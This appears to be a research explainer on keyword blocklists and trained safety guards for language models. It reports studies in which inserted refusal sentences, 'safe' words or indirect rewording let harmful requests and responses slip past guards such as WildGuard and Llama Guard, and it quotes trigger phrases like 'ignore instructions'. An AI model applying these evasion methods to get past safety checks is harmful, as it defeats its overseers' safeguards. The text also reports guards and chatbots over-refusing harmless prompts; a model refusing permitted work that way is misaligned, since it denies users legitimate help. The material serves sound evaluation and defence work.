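Operators can add exceptions for harmless strings that contain a listed term, such as "forget" when "forge" is on the list. The program should skip only the harmless string and check the rest of the text. If an exception clears the whole text, a request to forge a document that also contains "forget" will pass.

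### Lists beside a classifier

Large providers run custom lists alongside their classifiers. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes these lists for Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosting models. Microsoft offers them in Foundry and in Content Safety, its moderation service.

| | Matching | Limits | On a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Exact | 10,000 items of up to three words | Blocks the text or only reports the match |
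| Microsoft Foundry | Exact or regular expression | 10,000 terms per list, up to 1,000 characters each | Blocks the prompt or cuts off the response |
| Microsoft Content Safety | Terms and phrases | 10,000 terms across all lists, up to 128 characters each | Reports the match, then stops or continues the analysis |

Bedrock's limit of three words rules out "never saw a doctor", the most telling phrase in the indirect request for a doctor's note.

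On these services, a match does not change the classifier's rating. In one of Microsoft's examples for Foundry, the classifier rates a prompt safe in all four categories of harm, and a custom list blocks the response anyway. Content Safety can either stop as soon as a term matches and return no ratings, or continue and return both the match and the ratings.

An operator could also treat a match as evidence and lower the threshold for texts that contain the term. For example, the guard might flag texts with the word "forge" at a score of 0.2 and all others at 0.5. A blacksmith's question about a forge would pass if it scored below 0.2. The indirect request for a doctor's note, with its hypothetical score of 0.30, would also pass, because it doesn't contain the word and its threshold is therefore 0.5.

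People who build training data use matches in similar ways. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes scoring web addresses by the listed words they contain, weighted by severity. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers blocked a whole site if the share of its pages with listed expressions passed a threshold. They adjusted that threshold by hand to favour recall, accepting that they would block many harmless sites.

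### Judging a single term

An operator can test a term on a random sample of labelled traffic before adding it. The term's precision is the share of requests containing it that are harmful. Its added recall is the share of all harmful requests that it catches and the existing checks miss. Suppose a sample of 100,000 requests includes 200 for forged documents, and the classifier already catches 120 of them. Three candidate terms give these invented counts:

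| Term | Requests containing it | Harmful | Precision | Harmful and not yet caught | Added recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fake sick note" | 12 | 11 | 92% | 2 | 1% |
| "forge" (whole word) | 50 | 20 | 40% | 4 | 2% |
| "doctor's note" | 800 | 40 | 5% | 24 | 12% |

"Fake sick note" has the highest precision but adds only two catches, because the classifier already catches most requests worded that bluntly. "Doctor's note" raises recall the most, but it also flags 760 harmless requests, about 32 for each new catch. If the classifier had flagged none of those 760, the term would be worth adding only if a miss were more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems unlikely for a sick note.

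The sample has to be random. If the operator labels only requests the existing checks flagged, every new term will have an added recall of zero. The operator should also choose terms on one sample and test them on another, since a term picked because it appears in certain harmful requests will perform better on those requests than on new traffic. The difference between "fake sick note" and "forge" could easily be due to chance, since they add only two and four new catches.

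### Where lists work well

Lists are most useful for fixed strings, such as slurs with no innocent use, product names, or the serial number of a leaked document. A classifier may not recognize a product that came out last week, but an operator can add its name to a list at once. Microsoft says changes to its lists usually take effect within five minutes. Checking a text against thousands of strings also takes far less computing power than running a language model on it.

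A keyword list's decisions are easy to inspect. Content Safety returns the term that matched, so a reviewer can see why the list flagged a text. If the term was a mistake, the operator can delete it, which affects only texts that matched it. A classifier's score of 0.85 doesn't show what in the text produced it, and retraining the classifier to correct one error may change its scores for many other texts.

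Even so, Microsoft says its classifiers are enough for most moderation and presents lists as a way to add terms that matter to a particular application.

### Innocent matches and words with several senses

In 1996, Doug Blackie tried to register with the internet provider AOL and gave his home as Scunthorpe, an English town whose name contains an obscenity. According to RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum about computer risks, the registration program rejected his details until he spelled the town "Sconthorpe". AOL then announced that it would use that spelling from then on. Tedium (2016) adds that a spokeswoman told the local newspaper that AOL was working on a fix.

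Whole-word matching would have prevented the problem, but similar mistakes still happen. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a 2020 *Guardian* report that Twitter's anti-porn filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, off the list of trending topics. Misspellings of his name trended instead.

Matching whole words doesn't help when a word has several senses. A list that contains "sex" and "forge" also flags a medical form that asks for a patient's sex and an article about a blacksmith's forge.

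Quotation causes false alarms too. A user may paste in an abusive message and ask how to reply, or a teacher may ask what a slur means. Counter-speech, which argues against hateful language, often has to repeat some of it. Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive when a member of the group uses it. A keyword list takes none of this context into account. A classifier can use the surrounding words, but it may also learn in training to rely too much on individual ones.

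### Whose text a blocklist removes

Dodge and colleagues audited the search-engine list's effect on training data rather than live requests. They studied C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which is a collection of web pages for training language models. Its creators dropped every page that contained any word on the list. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

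Some of the other 69% of pages were also removed correctly, because the list was meant to remove hateful and toxic text as well. Dodge and colleagues checked a smaller sample by hand, 50 excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, so most of the removals in this sample were correct.

The audit found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues estimated dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. Part of the gap may come from this model, which classifies pages by their wording and could have mistaken slang or swearing for a sign of African American English. But the gap is nearly sevenfold, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists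 to build training data from the web.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested the C4 list, a list based on the hate-term collection Hatebase, and three classifiers on web pages from August 2024. For each filter, they measured what share of mentions of named people would be lost if the sentences it flagged were removed. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. The Hatebase list and the classifiers removed less than 1% in every group.

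The gap between women and men partly reflects what the filters target. The C4 list mostly matched sexual words, and "pornographic actor" was the occupation the lists and classifiers together removed most often among Western women. The percentages are much lower than in the 2021 audit, partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences, while the creators of C4 removed whole pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier recorded whom a text mentions, not the dialect of its author, so their study doesn't replace the earlier result on dialect.

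Checking each term individually would have improved the hate list. Its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", phrases common in harmless text.

### Wordings that nobody has listed

Once people learn that a term is on a list, they can switch to another. The misspellings of Cummings's name got past Twitter's filter by accident, but people can also agree on a code word. By the time the operator notices the code word and adds it to the list, they may be using a different one. The recall a term adds on last month's traffic may therefore overstate what it will catch next month.

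A list also covers only the languages its authors wrote it for. Microsoft's ready-made profanity list is in English. Operators can add words from other languages, but the same string can be offensive in one language and harmless in another. For example, "slut" is the Swedish word for "end". Classifiers are more flexible. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) claims that the Standard tier's content filters can handle typing errors and up to 60 languages.

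Reframing a request makes it harder to catch than misspelling or translating it, because the new version may contain no equivalent of a listed word. Dodge and colleagues similarly note that hateful and lewd text can rely on innuendo and avoid "bad" words altogether.

Suppose an operator finds the indirect request for a doctor's note in the logs and writes a pattern for "doctor's note" followed by "never saw a doctor". The pattern would flag almost no harmless requests, but it would miss an employee who writes "I didn't make it to the clinic". If a request has four parts and each part has ten natural wordings, it can take 10,000 forms. A single regular expression can cover all of them with forty alternatives, but only if the operator thinks of all forty. If the employee asks for a film prop instead, the request has different parts, which those alternatives may not cover.

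The operator could also list a broader term, such as "doctor's note" alone. This would catch the indirect request however the employee worded the rest, but it would also flag 760 harmless requests in the invented sample. It would still miss a request for "a letter from the clinic", and listing "letter" would flag everyone who asked for help with a cover letter.

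## Why trained classifiers also react to words

Many trained safety classifiers still depend heavily on particular words, as keyword lists do, even though they read the whole text. If a word nearly always comes with one label in the training data, a classifier can get most labels right by detecting the word, without learning anything about what the sender wants. This reliance is called a keyword shortcut.

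### How training rewards the shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the labels. If p is the probability it gives to "harmful", the usual loss is −ln p for a harmful text and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. Suppose 1,000 training texts contain the word "forge", of which 950 are harmful requests to forge documents and 50 are harmless texts about blacksmiths. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on these texts. If it learns just to output 0.95 whenever "forge" appears, the loss drops to 0.20. Learning to tell the two kinds of text apart could reduce the loss by at most another 0.20, and is much harder.

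The score of 0.95 fits the training data but may not fit live traffic. In the invented sample used earlier to judge keywords, only 20 of the 50 requests containing "forge" were harmful. If nearly every harmful training example contains an alarming word, the classifier also learns to treat the lack of one as evidence that a text is harmless. The indirect request for a doctor's note may then get a low score because it contains no such word.

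Real training data often has this imbalance. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes it in the data used to train defences against prompt attacks, where phrases such as "ignore instructions" appear often in the attacks but rarely in the harmless examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that many synthetic safety datasets contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the condition for a shortcut as

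I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

where x is the prompt, φ(x) is a surface feature such as a word, z is the label, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Taken literally, this can't hold for correctly labelled data, because the intent then determines the label completely and no word can reveal more. A more plausible explanation is that words are easier for a classifier to pick up than intentions, even when they are a less reliable guide.

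### Finding the words

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for these words in the training data of public guards. They scored each word w and label y by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive if the word makes the label more likely. Multiplying by p(w, y) gives more weight to common words.

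Suppose the training text has a million words, half of them from harmful prompts. "Forge" occurs 100 times, 95 of them in harmful prompts, so its LMI for "harmful" is 0.000095 · ln(0.95/0.5), or about 0.00006. "Write" occurs 8,000 times, 6,000 of them in harmful prompts, so its LMI is 0.006 · ln(0.75/0.5), or about 0.0024. "Write" scores 40 times as high, although "forge" is much better evidence of harm in any single prompt.

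This weighting explains why the top entries in the real list look harmless. In WildGuard's training data, the five strongest signs of a harmless prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The signs of a harmful prompt included "write", "create" and "generate". Tasawong and colleagues trace this to the synthetic part of the data, where harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. The shortcut therefore involves grammar as well as alarming vocabulary. In the doctor's note example, the blunt request is a command, while the indirect one ends in a question.

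### Adding words to see what changes

Tasawong and colleagues tested whether guards use these words by taking the 100 with the highest scores for "harmful" and stringing between 1 and 100 of them together at random. They counted the strings as harmless because none was a sentence or contained a request. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these strings as they got longer, in contrast to strings of random words. The test is somewhat artificial, since a long string of words about violence does suggest a topic, and flagging it might be a reasonable precaution.

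The opposite test is more relevant to disguised requests. Tasawong and colleagues appended words associated with "safe" to 683 harmful prompts without changing what the prompts asked for. The prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals that also contains toxic prompts. NemoGuard wrongly accepted up to 135 of them and WildGuard up to 20. Judging by their recall on the unaltered benchmark, they would have missed about 40 and 5 without the added words, so the words changed about 14% of NemoGuard's verdicts and 2% of WildGuard's. Both guards respond to such words, but they still flagged most of the prompts.

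Differences between benchmarks fit the same pattern. In the harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data, 33.0% of words are safe-associated and 16.5% are harm-associated. In JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts are mostly commands, the figures are 3.7% and 31.2%. Judging by its precision and recall on JailbreakBench, WildGuard flagged about 45 of the 100 harmless prompts. In XSTest, whose harmless prompts are mostly questions, it flagged about 3 of 250. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because JailbreakBench's harmless prompts also cover topics close to those of the harmful ones.

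Tasawong and colleagues also tried other thresholds and ran into the same overconfidence that Liu and colleagues had found in WildGuard, so changing WildGuard's threshold would probably not help much.

### Subtracting the shortcut

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of the words without retraining the guard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps every keyword, and ran the guard again. They treated its output on the shuffled text as the part due to keywords and subtracted it:

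f_CFI(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(do(X))

CFI stands for counterfactual inference, f(X) for the guard's logits on the prompt, and do(X) for the shuffled prompt. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of words in the prompt that are associated with a label. By setting λ to zero for one label, they could correct for harm-associated and safe-associated words separately. WildGuard's averages over six benchmarks were:

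| Correction at full strength (α = 1) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| For harm-associated words | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| For safe-associated words | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Correcting for harm-associated words reduced false alarms but raised the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard missed from 6.4% to 13.7%. A weaker correction (α = 0.6) gave a slightly better F1 of 80.8%, with 90.9% recall and 72.7% precision. Correcting for safe-associated words caught more harmful prompts but also raised more false alarms.

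Unlike temperature scaling, this correction varies by prompt, so it can change how prompts rank. Yet the result looks much like that of moving the threshold. One likely reason is that shuffled words still carry legitimate evidence. A prompt that contains "forge", "doctor's" and "note" in any order is more suspicious than one about the weather, and the subtraction removes that evidence along with the shortcut. Tasawong and colleagues do not test whether the correction works better than moving the threshold. They conclude that developers need to deal with shortcuts during training, when a classifier can still learn to use something better.

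### Refusals that clear a harmful answer

Guards that check responses can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, the data used to train WildGuard. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training data for a family of guards called GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. The imbalance arises because developers typically get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without it. But a response can contain a refusal and still give harmful information.

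Feng and colleagues tested nine guards by adding one short refusal sentence to harmful responses. This is a cleaner test than adding up to 100 words, because the harmful content stays the same and the insertion is a natural sentence. A guard failed on a response if it flagged the original but cleared it after at least one of three such insertions. As a control, they inserted neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France.

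WildGuard stopped flagging 37.7% of the 282 harmful responses in its own test set when the refusal came first, compared with 0.7% for the neutral sentences. It had originally flagged only 67.4% of the responses, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct detections. The rates for the two GuardReasoner models were 21.7% and 16.0%, compared with about 5% for the neutral sentences. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, had rates of 6.0% to 18.1%, depending on the version. Smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

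Two guards trained on another dataset, Aegis2, failed on only about 5%, close to their control rates. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added harmless responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or offering other help. This supports the idea that the training data causes the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways.

A shortcut can also involve a whole idea, which no list of words would reveal. In tests of WildGuard, a fragment of a refusal sentence that did not itself express refusal caused no failures. The two words that began the refusal caused a failure rate of 4.6%, and the full sentence caused a rate of 21.4%. WildGuard seems to have learned to recognise refusals and treat them as proof of harmlessness.

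Feng and colleagues also found a partial fix. In seven of the guards, they identified and switched off the internal components most involved in the failures, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components examined. The average failure rate with the refusal at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 hardly changed, so the guards probably raised more false alarms. The fix requires access to the guard's internals, which operators who rent a guard from a provider don't have.

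### Trigger words in defences against prompt attacks

Some classifiers look for prompt attacks, in which a user or a document tries to override an application's instructions. These attacks often contain stock phrases, but harmless prompts can contain the same words. Li and colleagues tested five such classifiers on 113 harmless prompts, each with three words common in attacks, and then removed those words. The share flagged was:

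| Classifier | With trigger words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues' finding that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50% comes from comparing harmless prompts that contain trigger words with a different set of harmless prompts. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of the different set, and its rate was 49 percentage points higher on the prompts with trigger words. Removing the words from those same prompts lowers the rate by only 11 points, so something else about the prompts must account for most of the gap. Trigger words have a large effect on ProtectAIv2, and they cause most of PromptGuard2's few false alarms. Deepset's classifier flags almost all the prompts with or without them.

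Models can also use position in the prompt as a shortcut for spotting attacks. Li and colleagues gave language models two harmless questions in one prompt. On one benchmark, Llama 3 trained with StruQ, a defense against prompt attacks, refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. StruQ trains the answering model rather than a separate classifier, using examples in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt.

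More recent figures differ widely between guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares false alarms on harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. The rate for IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.8% with one word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, raised no false alarms. But ShieldGemma also missed half of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, which makes its result less impressive.

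### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest, the usual test for this kind of false alarm, contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote them by hand to see whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The harmless prompts come in ten types, 25 of each. Some use a word in another sense ("a can of coke") or figuratively ("kill time"). Others name a harmless target ("kill weeds"), place the act in a video game, or ask what a word means. The rest are questions about historical events, privacy questions about public figures or fictional characters, and nonsensical questions about discrimination.

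The harmful prompts are minimal edits of the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model can't handle both correctly by refusing every prompt that contains "kill" or by answering everything.

In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in a video game, often while acknowledging that the question was about a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts too strongly to certain words or phrases.

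Researchers now also use XSTest to test guards. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% for its guard, Arbiter. But figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down" still caused false alarms in the guard described in *GLiGuard* (2026). The paper adds that some of the other apparent false alarms were prompts that a benchmark should arguably have labelled harmful.

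A guard can have a low false-positive rate on XSTest without recognising a request's purpose. Karne found that Llama Guard 3, as released, flagged only 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but it also caught only about 5% of the answered requests in indirect wording. After fine-tuning on requests in their original wording, it flagged 37% of the harmless prompts, so ordinary training data can make a guard flag many harmless prompts even if it rarely did before.

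XSTest also provides evidence against the strongest version of the shortcut claim, that WildGuard merely counts words its training data associates with "safe" or "harmful". XSTest's harmful prompts contain far more "safe" words than "harmful" ones (36.2% against 13.5%), so a classifier that only counted words would miss most of them. WildGuard caught 91.5%, according to Tasawong and colleagues.

### Activation probes

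An activation probe trained on unbalanced data can also learn keyword shortcuts. Its input is activations rather than text, but activations still carry information about individual words.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. On test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were right at least 98% of the time. Naive Bayes was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. So a high score on such data does not show that a probe has learned more than vocabulary.

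A language model then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the resulting prompts as harmless. When the language model also rephrased the prompts, that share rose to between 83% and 100% in the tests on two of the datasets. The probes apparently relied more on sentence structure than on alarming words, much as WildGuard's data links commands with harm. Alarming words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

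*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, removed the words that best predicted the label. The probes' AUROC then fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. Chance is 0.5, so the probes were now usually ranking harmless prompts above harmful ones. Something left in the prompts must have reversed the ranking, perhaps another pattern from the training data or a side effect of removing the words. The result shows that the probes depended heavily on those words, but the models' activations may still contain information about intent.

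The paper proposes a remedy, Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share vocabulary. In a pilot study, this probe was substantially more robust on such pairs than standard probes.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, offers more encouraging evidence that training data matters. He trained probes for four models on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, and tested them on prompt types left out of training. Their AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. When the training data made alarming words less useful for telling the labels apart, the probes learned something beyond those words.

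That advantage shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, where the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that probes respond partly to whether a prompt looks harmful.

### Test data with the same overt wording

A shortcut does not show up in test results if the test prompts contain the same cues as the training prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, have this weakness. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists the 40 most frequent words, pairs of words and three-word phrases in the two sets combined. Many state the harmful aim openly, such as "steal confidential information" and "commit identity theft". Others, such as "without getting caught", use only ordinary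 words but reveal the aim in context.

Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, argue that real attackers rarely reveal their intent so openly. That is plausible for people who know a guard is screening their requests, but Golchin and Wetter analysed only the datasets, not real traffic. Some people make blunt requests, and a guard still has to catch them.

The requests also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity of every pair of requests in each set. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another at a similarity of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At a looser cut-off of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in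 its GSM8K comparison sample.

Duplicates make a test look more precise than it is. With 520 independent requests and a recall of 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If only 100 of those requests are distinct, it is about 3 points. Duplicates also weaken the usual safeguard of choosing a threshold on one half of the data and checking it on the other, because near-copies of the same request can end up in both halves.

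Golchin and Wetter found that language models complied with requests far more often once the overt cues were removed, even though the aim stayed the same. They tested models that answer requests, not the classifiers that guard them, so their results don't establish how large the effect is in classifiers.

### What this does to the threshold

When the harmful requests in the tuning data are overtly worded, the chosen threshold fits that wording. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports a similar effect with AdvBench, whose requests scored so high that almost any threshold seemed to work. The operator sees high recall and few false alarms, so has no reason to lower the threshold.

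Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts, the same thresholds caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34%, because those prompts scored lower. This doesn't directly measure the effect of disguise, since OR-Bench's prompts come from a different source and are not disguised versions of XSTest's. The probes had also trained on the XSTest prompts, which probably made their scores there more extreme than on new text and may explain part of the drop. But an operator who tunes a guard on its own training data, or on a benchmark much like it, risks a similar drop.

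The same could happen with the doctor's note. Suppose an operator tunes only on blunt requests, which score about 0.97 in the invented example. A threshold of 0.9 would then give perfect recall in testing, but it would let through both the indirect request at 0.30 and the plain one at 0.85, in which the employee admits he wasn't ill.

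## What happens when a harmful request is reworded

Rewording a harmful request can lower its risk score without changing what the sender asks for. Whether the classifier still catches it depends on how many harmless texts score at least as high.

### A model with invented scores

Suppose a guard's scores follow bell curves (normal distributions) with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests score 0 on average, blunt harmful requests 4, and indirect harmful requests 1.5. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, a threshold τ gives

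false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(τ)

recall = 1 − Φ(τ − μ)

where μ is the average score of the harmful requests in question. An operator who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% sets τ at 2.33. Other targets give other thresholds:

| False-positive rate | Threshold | Recall, blunt | Recall, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% | 6% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 95% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 99% | 44% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 99.7% | 59% |
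| 56% | −0.14 | nearly 100% | 95% |

This guard would have to flag more than half of harmless traffic to catch indirect requests as reliably as it catches blunt ones at the 1% setting.

AUROC does little to reveal the guard's low recall on indirect requests at a 1% false-positive rate. In the model, AUROC equals Φ(μ/√2), which is 0.998 for blunt requests and still 0.86 for indirect ones. It averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, most of which an operator could never use. Overall recall can also be misleading. On a test set with nine blunt requests for every indirect one, the guard catches about 88% of requests at the 1% rate. Rescaling the scores would not help, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

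### One request in three wordings

Karne tested real guards on 647 requests, changing only the wording of each. The requests come from three public benchmarks, StrongREJECT (286), Aegis 2.0 (193) and HarmBench (168). Each request has an indirect version that only implies the aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version with no softening. One of the three is the benchmark's original text, and a language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. Only 14 of the original texts were indirect, while 335 were blunt, which fits Golchin and Wetter's complaint that benchmark requests state their aims too openly.

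An indirect version of a request may use a hypothetical case, a story, a third person or a pretext, so the test changes the request's framing as well as its vocabulary.

Two language models rated the explicitness of every rewrite from 1 to 10 and checked whether it kept the intent of the original request. Karne accepted a set of three rewrites only if both models found the intent unchanged and the average rating rose by at least two points at each step. For 242 of the requests, this took more than one attempt. The final ratings averaged 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1 for the three rewrites.

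Two people then looked at 100 of the sets in shuffled order. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they ranked all three versions in the intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

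The versions also differ in ways other than tone. A blunt version may name the victim or mention that the act is illegal, and a guard should raise its score for this extra evidence of bad intent. The indirect versions are the longest, with a median of 46 tokens compared with 20 for the direct ones. Karne began with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29, mostly about biology, that Claude refused to rewrite, so the results provide little evidence about some of the most dangerous requests.

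### How often the model complied

The protected model in the main test was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It answered 12 of the 647 requests when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct and 340 when it was indirect. It refused 344 requests in all eight attempts when the wording was blunt but answered them in a softer version. It answered 284 of these only in the indirect version.

Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original request instead of the softened one, to check whether the indirect request was simply a milder request. If it was, Gemma was right to answer and a guard would be right to let it through. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Two people who read 200 of the answers judged that nearly all of them gave usable help with the original request.

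### What the guards flagged

Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The threshold then stayed the same for all three versions. The guards flagged these shares of the 647 requests:

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | AUROC, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 |
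| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 |

All four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. For three of them, the drop from blunt to indirect requests was smaller than in the invented model, where scores follow bell curves and a guard with an AUROC of about 0.86 catches only 20% of indirect requests. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard have almost the same AUROC, yet one caught 40% and the other 59%. An operator can't infer recall at a strict threshold from AUROC, either in the model or in practice.

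Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so close to 1 that its 1% threshold lies within a hundred-millionth of 1, where numerical noise determines some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

### Recall on answered requests

These flag rates cover all 647 requests, including those that Gemma would have refused. Recall on answered requests excludes the refused ones, which leaves 340 requests in indirect wording. The last column below shows how many of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording got past the guard.

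| Guard | Recall where Gemma refused | Recall where Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

Every guard had lower recall on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused. The two recall figures in each row would be about equal if the guards' verdicts were unrelated to Gemma's. The answered requests are also the only ones where catching the request prevents an answer. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap is small in indirect wording but large in direct wording, where it caught 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the 71 answered ones. Gemma answered only 12 of the blunt versions, too few for a firm comparison.

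Severity could explain part of the gap, since Gemma may answer the milder requests while the guards flag the worse ones. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm and found the gap in all eight when pooling the four guards, although it disappeared for individual guards in a few categories. Severity can still vary within a category. The 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another are better evidence, because each request is compared with itself.

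### Lowering the threshold

Karne also moved the thresholds, from a false-positive rate of 0.1% up to 10%. The guards missed this many of the 344 requests:

| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 309 | 294 | 272 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 164 | 103 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 133 | 80 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 112 | 108 | 108 |

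The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less precise than the others. At the 1% setting, it missed 153 in the main comparison and 162 here, and its actual false-positive rates at the last two settings were 4.0% and 7.2%.

Lowering the threshold helped some guards catch many more of the 344 requests. WildGuard went from catching about half to 89%, and Qwen3Guard from 29% to 75%, but Llama Guard 3 still missed about four out of five. Karne concludes that loosening the threshold doesn't close the gap, which is true of the ratio between recall on refused and on answered requests. That ratio stayed above 1 for every guard at every setting. But the number of misses matters more to an operator, and one who uses Llama Guard 3 would reduce it far more by changing the guard than by changing the threshold.

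These gains come with ten times as many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful and all 1,000 resemble these 344, the case where loosening the threshold helps most. Raising WildGuard's false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% would catch about 400 more harmful requests and flag about 90,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each extra catch.

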